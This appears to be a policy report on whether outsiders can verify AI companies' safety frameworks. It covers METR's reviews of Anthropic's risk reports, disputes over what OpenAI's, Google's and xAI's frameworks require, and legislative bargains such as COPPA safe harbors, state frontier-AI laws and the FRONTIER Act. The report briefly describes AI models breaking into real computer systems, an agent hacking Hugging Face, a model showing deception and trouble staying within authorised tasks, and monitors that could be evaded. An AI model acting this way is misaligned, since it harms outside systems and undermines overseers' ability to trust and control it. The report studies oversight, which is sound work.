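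## Checking whether outsiders can verify an AI company's safety framework

However good a safety test or proof is, someone at the company has to act on the result. A frontier safety framework is the company's promise to do so. Before accepting that promise in place of outside oversight, a regulator needs to know whether an outsider can check that the company keeps it, and whether the company can change the promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

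Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic, partly because the company has let METR, an evaluation organisation, study its internal records. Its failings are therefore easier to see than those of companies that disclose less.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic publishes reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. The second, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long and raises the company's estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it attacked an outside software project.

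In the *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supports this estimate with several claims. Its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. Severe misalignment that the company has missed is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behavior. If it does, the company's controls are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The estimate could therefore be right even if one of these claims is weak.

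In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. They had no other access for this review, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments without altering any conclusion.

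Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because training or safeguards would have prevented one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

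METR accepted that the harm to expect without any protection (*h* in the earlier calculation) was small, but did not accept that the safeguards stop a large share of it (*s*). A developer who wants relief in return for its safeguards needs to prove that *s* is large. If a more capable model raised *h* tenfold and the safeguards worked no better, the remaining harm would also rise tenfold.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But leaving them out made the public evidence too favorable, and an ordinary reader could not correct for that.

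METR had reached a similar verdict in May on the February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. In both reviews, a regulator who asked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion would not have learned of its objections to the evidence.

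The phrase "reviewed by METR" can also mean very different amounts of checking. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It saw five passages that were missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

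Outside review can be useful even before the reviewer finds anything. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling material for METR, the company found transcripts that the search had missed, and that these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

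Some failures are almost impossible for outsiders to detect. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters for dangerous requests and revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so someone with only the published framework could hardly have noticed it.

### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

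Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, because a company with such AI might build stronger models faster than anyone can test them. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below "a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close to two Anthropic thought the speed-up might be.

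METR then spent 11 weeks examining the question. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team interviewed about 15 employees and studied staffing, computing power and the performance of unreleased models, but did not ask to use those models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

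Part of the evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025, and its main estimate was that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward. Uncertainty in the models' scores puts the estimate between 1.5 and 2.8, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks put it between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR also judged that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this a subjective estimate.

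Readers cannot check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

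Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the RSP, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a plausible and arguably responsible reason to withhold evidence from the public, but not from a regulator bound by confidentiality. The nuclear regulator saw the earthquake cut-off that NuScale kept secret from the public and could refuse to approve the method, whereas METR could only publish an opinion.

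The assessment also exposed a disagreement about whether Anthropic had reached its threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the assessment and the RSP, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

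### The evaluators' independence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, the company announced that it was giving six people from METR access to its internal tools and systems, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their October review under the older terms.

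*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no power that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules on auditors' independence would probably force METR to step aside.

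The objection about power is the stronger one. METR has repeatedly published findings that were awkward for Anthropic and did its work on Mythos 5.1 without payment, so it is less dependent on the company than Boeing's delegates were on Boeing. But it cannot demand a document or delay a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

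Companies can avoid heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside companies. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### Disputes over what the frameworks require

Even with full access, an evaluator can check a rule only if its meaning is clear. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes what followed from the perspective of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies break their own policies.

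Gallagher argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without help. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

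OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense as policy, because a misaligned model that cannot carry out a long plan is less dangerous. But under that interpretation, the safeguards became compulsory only once a model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate. The NRC treated missing evidence as a reason to refuse Oklo's application. A framework could likewise require the safeguards unless the company shows that the model lacks long-range autonomy.

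The second dispute, also in February, concerned Google's Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on hard problems. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". An upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher compares Deep Think with the ordinary model, not the previous Deep Think, so part of that gap may come from the extra thinking time.

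When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson answered that the Deep Think upgrade ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had also run further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which is plausible but unproven.

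Whether the promise applied depended on what counted as a model update. If Deep Think was just a new way of running an old model, Google could argue that the promise did not apply, despite the large increase in performance. In the words Gallagher quotes, Google also promises evaluations but does not say it will publish them. Google may therefore have kept its promise, but nobody outside the company could confirm it.

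Numerical limits help less than one might expect. Under its 2025 framework, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week after publishing this rule, xAI released a model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. No independent body could settle any of these disputes before release, so each company acted on its own interpretation.

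### Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause

A company can also rewrite a clear rule. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped the commitment to pause if the company could not meet its safety thresholds.

Gallagher reports two reasons from inside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *TIME* the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

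Both reasons have merit, but neither supports relying on a framework in place of oversight. A company that must stop work when it finds a dangerous capability has a motive not to find one, so removing the penalty may produce more honest reports. But an outside body that judged the models' capabilities would be under less pressure to find them harmless. A pause by one careful company may let a less careful one take the lead, but a rule that applied to every company would not put the careful ones at a disadvantage. In 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their own safety policies once they became inconvenient.

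Anthropic wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's law on safety frameworks. According to Gallagher, it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed RSP remains voluntary. An auditor might therefore confirm that Anthropic complies with its legally binding framework without learning much about safety. Anthropic also kept changing the RSP after February, and by August it had updated the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

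Amodei defended both the revised RSP and the second framework in an October reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the defence as a need for flexibility. Amodei also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as its strong biological safeguards and its support for California's law, and argued that a company at the frontier can raise standards for the whole industry. These decisions are evidence of good intentions, but a regulator cannot infer from them which commitments will survive the next revision.

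Criticism grew in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers also cited the dropped commitment to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Their range of views shows that distrust of the company extends well beyond one faction, but the number of signatures is not evidence of how safe its models are.

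### Releases and thresholds that did bind

Companies sometimes follow their safety policies even when doing so slows their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The month before, an AI agent it was testing had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The reported problems were more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

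Giving up a flagship release is much better evidence than a published promise, because it costs the company revenue and gives its rivals time. It shows that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a product. However, OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and outsiders cannot tell from one shelved model how many others fell short but were released anyway. A regulator would also need the results for the models that OpenAI released.

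Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The threshold applies in either case. Karnofsky had worried that the old policy pushed the company to deny such findings, so the announcement somewhat supports his view that a less rigid policy allows more candor.

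Anthropic also made the announcement five days after METR published its assessment, in a filing for its planned share sale, where misleading investors can lead to legal liability. The episode therefore cannot show how Anthropic would have applied the threshold without outside scrutiny, though the timing does not prove that either kind of scrutiny changed the company's decision.

### The Future of Life Institute's comparison

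The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts reviewed public documents and survey answers collected up to 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged their grades. Five of the companies answered the survey. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for the two areas most relevant here.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
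|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Anthropic has the best grade for its safety framework, even though the panel criticised it for dropping the promise to pause. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such promises. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud avoided an F for safety frameworks without having published one, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation.

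The grades are expert opinions rather than measurements of harm. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing, so publishing more can raise a company's grade.

The institute also works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and in October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement. A company that opposes such a ban can therefore lose credit even if it follows its own framework faithfully, although this one indicator is unlikely to explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI.

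The index is more useful to a regulator for its findings about who makes decisions. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could stop a release without the executives' agreement. The institute found no procedure at xAI that links crossing a threshold to a release decision. A regulator could ask each company to settle these points in writing without seeing a model or a trade secret.

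## Choosing what the law gives in return for safeguards

Legislators can encourage companies to keep their safety promises by offering something in return, such as fewer inspections or protection from lawsuits. The United States has done this with children's privacy since 2001. The results matter for AI because several AI bills would rely on private checkers, as the children's privacy arrangement does.

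### The children's privacy programs

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It also lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, approve safe harbor programs. A trade body or company writes guidelines and submits them to the FTC, which asks for public comments and has 180 days to decide. The guidelines must protect children at least as well as the FTC's own rule. The program must review each member at least once a year and discipline those that break the guidelines.

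A website that joins a program and follows its guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's rule. If it breaks the guidelines, it is usually accountable to the program instead of the FTC. This resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite described, except that the websites pay a private checker that stands between them and the state.

In November 2014 the FTC accused one of these checkers, TRUSTe, of skipping more than 1,000 yearly reviews between 2006 and 2013 that it had advertised. That count covered all the privacy seals TRUSTe sold, not just those for children's websites. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and agreed to keep better records of its children's program. In 2017 it paid New York $100,000 after the state's attorney general found that it had not properly checked children's websites for tracking software.

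FTC staff warned another checker, Aristotle, in January 2021 that it might not be monitoring its members closely enough. Aristotle gave up its program, and the FTC took it off the approved list that August. Its members lost their safe harbor, even those that had followed the guidelines. But they still had to obey the FTC's rule, so children kept their legal protection.

Parents could not easily tell which websites belonged to a program. Until 2019, the games company Miniclip claimed to belong to a program that had ended its membership in 2015. Since the FTC changed its rule in 2025, programs have had to publish lists of their members and tell the FTC more about reviews, complaints and discipline. Every three years they must also report on the technology they use to check members.

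The FTC had approved both TRUSTe's and Aristotle's guidelines, but in each case the problem was how the program checked its members' compliance. A program funded by its members has little reason to look hard for violations, so the regulator has to inspect the program as well as approve its rules. None of this evidence shows whether members treat children's data better than other websites do.

### One developer and five bargains

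Larkfield, a hypothetical AI company, earns $2 billion a year. In its safety framework, it promises to block requests for help with biological weapons. A software update breaks the filter, and nobody at Larkfield notices for two months. The table shows what Larkfield would get under five possible bargains, and who outside its safety team might discover the fault.

| Bargain | What Larkfield does | What it gets | Who might find the fault |
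|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Writes its own safety rules and follows them | Freedom to choose its safeguards | A whistleblower |
| Presumption of compliance | Signs an approved code | An easier way to prove that it obeys the law | A regulator that asks for its records |
| Safe harbor from liability | Meets a listed standard | Protection from some lawsuits | A victim's lawyer, after the harm |
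| Private certification | Hires an approved assessor | Fewer government inspections | The assessor, if it tests the filter |
| Displacement of state law | Obeys one federal law | Freedom from state rules on the same subject | Federal officials, but not state ones |

A law can combine these bargains.

### California's failed bill of 2024

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which offered developers very little relief. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor each year and be able to shut a model down completely.

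By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published voluntary frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he was only asking large developers to do what they had already promised. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for amendments, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It acknowledged that the required protocols resembled its own framework and those of its rivals. But it pointed out that some companies had no such framework, and that nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its tests.

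Newsom vetoed the bill that September. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes his main objection that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be as dangerous. His objection concerns which models to cover and does not imply that the voluntary frameworks were good enough. None of the later state bills that CSIS compared included the shutdown requirement.

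### State laws that require a published framework

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 to align it with California's Senate Bill 53. Illinois followed in July with Senate Bill 315. The table compares the three state laws with the European Union's rules.

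| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 15 days | A yearly outside auditor and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
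| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Larkfield would violate California's law if it failed to run the filter it had promised. But no outsider routinely checks whether the filter is running, and Larkfield only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. It could also weaken the promise if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

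The penalties are small for companies of this size. Larkfield earns $1 million in less than four and a half hours. The EU's maximum fine would be about $60 million, or 11 days' revenue. New York originally allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers may still obey to protect their reputations, but a $1 million fine would be cheaper than a delay that cost tens of millions.

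Outside audits have been the most disputed part of these laws. CSIS found that New York's bill required them until fierce opposition led to their removal, and that California legislators added them to their bill in July 2025 and then removed them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to keep the requirement. The auditor checks whether the company complies with its own framework, so a vague framework is easier to satisfy. If Larkfield had promised only "appropriate" filtering, an auditor might find no violation. A yearly audit could also miss a fault that came and went between visits, unless the auditor read the filter's logs.

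New York relies more on officials. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The office can therefore demand more information as models change, without waiting for the legislature. Large developers must file disclosure statements every two years and pay for the office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

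Reporting duties also depend on what counts as an incident. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI told the European AI Office as well as the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify.

### The European code

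The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable models broad duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with industry and others, explains how to carry them out. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others have to show this some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

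The Act reserves the formal presumption of compliance for official European technical standards, though people often use the term for this too. Signing the code saves Larkfield work and reduces uncertainty, but does not excuse the broken filter. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can still demand documents, test the model, and restrict or recall it.

The code requires outside evaluation, but according to CSIS, a developer can skip it if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. Industry complained that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the group that drafted the measures for reducing risk, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for similar models saves effort when little has changed, but somebody has to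 judge the similarity. Much can depend on that judgement, as Google's defence of its Deep Think upgrade shows.

### Colorado and protection from lawsuits

Colorado's 2024 AI law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. A company that broke the law could defend itself by showing that it had found and corrected the violation on its own, and that it otherwise followed the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a similar standard.

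The state postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one before companies had to comply. The new law focuses on telling people when software influences a decision about them and giving them ways to challenge the result. It dropped the general duty of care and the compulsory risk-management programs. It also dropped the safe harbor, because that had been a defence against breaking those duties.

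So Colorado never found out whether the safe harbor worked. The safe harbor would have been hard to apply, because NIST wrote its framework as voluntary guidance. The framework suggests ways to identify, measure and manage risks but sets no minimum standard. Two companies could both claim to follow it while accepting very different amounts of discrimination.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 federal bill, would shield AI developers from some private lawsuits over mistakes made by doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use their products. In return, developers would publish technical documentation about their models. This would help a doctor learn a model's limits, but a patient could lose the right to sue the developer over an error that the documentation did not prevent.

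The threat of a lawsuit can also give developers a reason to buy safeguards. Suppose Larkfield faces a 1% chance each year of a $500 million claim, and an alarm that detects a broken filter would halve that chance. The alarm would save Larkfield an average of $2.5 million a year, so it is worth buying for $2 million. If a safe harbor covers the claim, the alarm saves Larkfield nothing. The safe harbor would have to require the alarm, or something as good, to make up for the lost incentive.

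### Who assesses the developers

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees. The bill would have the Department of Commerce license private assessors called independent verification organisations. Every six months, an assessor with access to a company's full operations and records would report on whether the company's safety practices were adequate.

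This goes further than Illinois, where the auditor checks compliance. But it applies only to a developer that, over three years, has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development. Larkfield earned $6 billion in that time. If it spent $8 billion, it would need only an auditor to certify that it followed its own framework. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, wants meeting either threshold to be enough, since a company could spend far more than $10 billion before it earned anything.

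King expects competition to improve the assessors, because developers will avoid slow or incompetent ones and Commerce can revoke the licence of any that do shoddy work. The lawyer Charlie Bullock fears that auditors will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He was criticising a draft bill, circulated in Congress by Anthropic, that would let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the draft would never let Commerce set standards for them. TRUSTe missed reviews even though it needed the FTC's approval, which supports Bullock's concern. The threat of losing a licence partly answers this concern if officials inspect the assessors often enough to make it credible.

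Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would start with government examiners because it thinks no healthy market of private assessors exists yet. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes letting private firms join later, but only the government would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate. Developers would pay assessors through a fund that the regulator runs. The plan also limits how much of an assessor's revenue can come from one developer and makes assessors rotate. In the final phase, the developer would choose one assessor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. If only the assigned assessor found Larkfield's broken filter, the regulator would have a reason to investigate the one Larkfield chose. The plan costs more than letting Larkfield hire one firm, but it deals directly with the conflict of interest in the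 COPPA programs.

### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes yearly outside audits and, once the government has the staff, a compulsory federal evaluation of the most capable models before their release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests models, would evaluate them and recommend changes. It could not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

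The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to evaluate their models. If five developers each submitted three models a year and CAISI could finish only ten evaluations by the deadline, five models would reach the public without a completed evaluation. A deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but this one makes the public bear the whole risk of CAISI being understaffed.

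Anthropic's position has varied. In June 2026 it proposed compulsory independent testing and legal authority for the government to block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). Its draft bill, which Politico published in October, would have made that authority hard to use. The Commerce Department would have needed a court order, and the court would not have deferred to the department or the evaluators. Hashim reports that the judge would have had to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not mention the harm of releasing the model.

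Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and automated AI research. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in a reply that the draft left out some of what the company wanted (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Even so, a company that calls for a power to block models should be willing to put a usable version of that power in its own bill.

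The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. ARI would allow a similar order to take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. That is quicker than Anthropic's draft in an emergency, and a judge would still review any longer suspension.

### Displacing state law

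OpenAI and Anthropic both want federal law to displace state rules on frontier safety in some circumstances. OpenAI wants this once its proposed federal framework is in place. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports displacing state rules only if the federal law meets a minimum standard. Anthropic's draft bill would have displaced the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and would have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Cimino later said this language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it.

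The case for one national rule is reasonable. A developer may already have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, and the duplicate paperwork may do little for safety. But states have also tried different approaches. If Congress had overridden their laws before July 2026, Illinois could not have introduced mandatory audits.

The FRONTIER Act would displace new state rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. It would leave consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states, according to BillTrack50. Its sponsors narrowed an earlier draft that more than 200 state legislators opposed.

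ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts overriding state law only narrowly, and only after Congress has passed a strong federal law. Under ARI's full plan, obeying a federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. If federal law gave Larkfield 15 days to report an incident, the company would still have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline. If federal law gave it 48 hours, one report would satisfy both. This avoids duplicate work without reducing protection, though companies and states would argue about which rules are equivalent.

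ARI also insists that compliance should never create a safe harbor, immunity or even a presumption against liability. OpenAI rejects "blanket safe harbors", which leaves room for limited ones. ARI's position keeps the incentive to buy the alarm in the earlier example. But a developer who did everything the regulator asked could still lose a lawsuit, so compliance would bring less certainty.

### What the developers want in exchange

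Leading developers now ask for some outside oversight. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists them:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models, and the government can block dangerous ones.
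- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies wait before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The law moderates how fast the whole industry advances.

Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one careless company could endanger everyone. He suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, more than four times the 14 days that Anthropic now waits voluntarily. He still rejects a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on AI capabilities and said developers should prove their safeguards before crossing each one.

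According to ARI, Google has also published a blueprint for federal legislation. ARI complains that no existing law or proposal would require a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The FRONTIER Act comes close because its assessors would have to judge adequacy, but they would judge each company individually rather than against a federal minimum standard.

In exchange for safeguards, the developers mostly want uniform and predictable rules. OpenAI asks for one national framework and legal certainty that lets competitors cooperate on safety. Predictability became more valuable in June, when the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily, using criteria that ARI calls unspecified. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, so that a slower pace at home does not let Chinese companies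 catch up. A limit that bound every rival would also remove one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

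The point about fixed costs is sound. A $5 million assessment would take 0.25% of Larkfield's yearly revenue but 25% of the revenue of a start-up that earned $20 million. However, the state laws apply their main duties only above $500 million in revenue, so that start-up would not pay. Sacks has a stronger argument about custom models, because the law would have to settle whether a business that adapts a frontier model becomes a frontier developer. VandeHei and Allen note the opposite danger, that people can download small models and remove their safeguards.

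Capture could also happen through weak rules. A large developer might gain more from replacing Illinois's audits with a self-certified evaluator than from burdening start-ups. Amodei's November principles would not allow this because testers would need a licence, but Anthropic's October draft would have allowed it. Legislators should therefore judge the companies by the text they support.

### Scope, expiry, access and withdrawal

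A legislator can limit the damage from a bad bargain by keeping the relief narrow. If Larkfield proves that its filter blocks requests about biological weapons, that could justify fewer inspections of the filter, but it would not justify exempting Larkfield from reporting a cyberattack or protecting whistleblowers.

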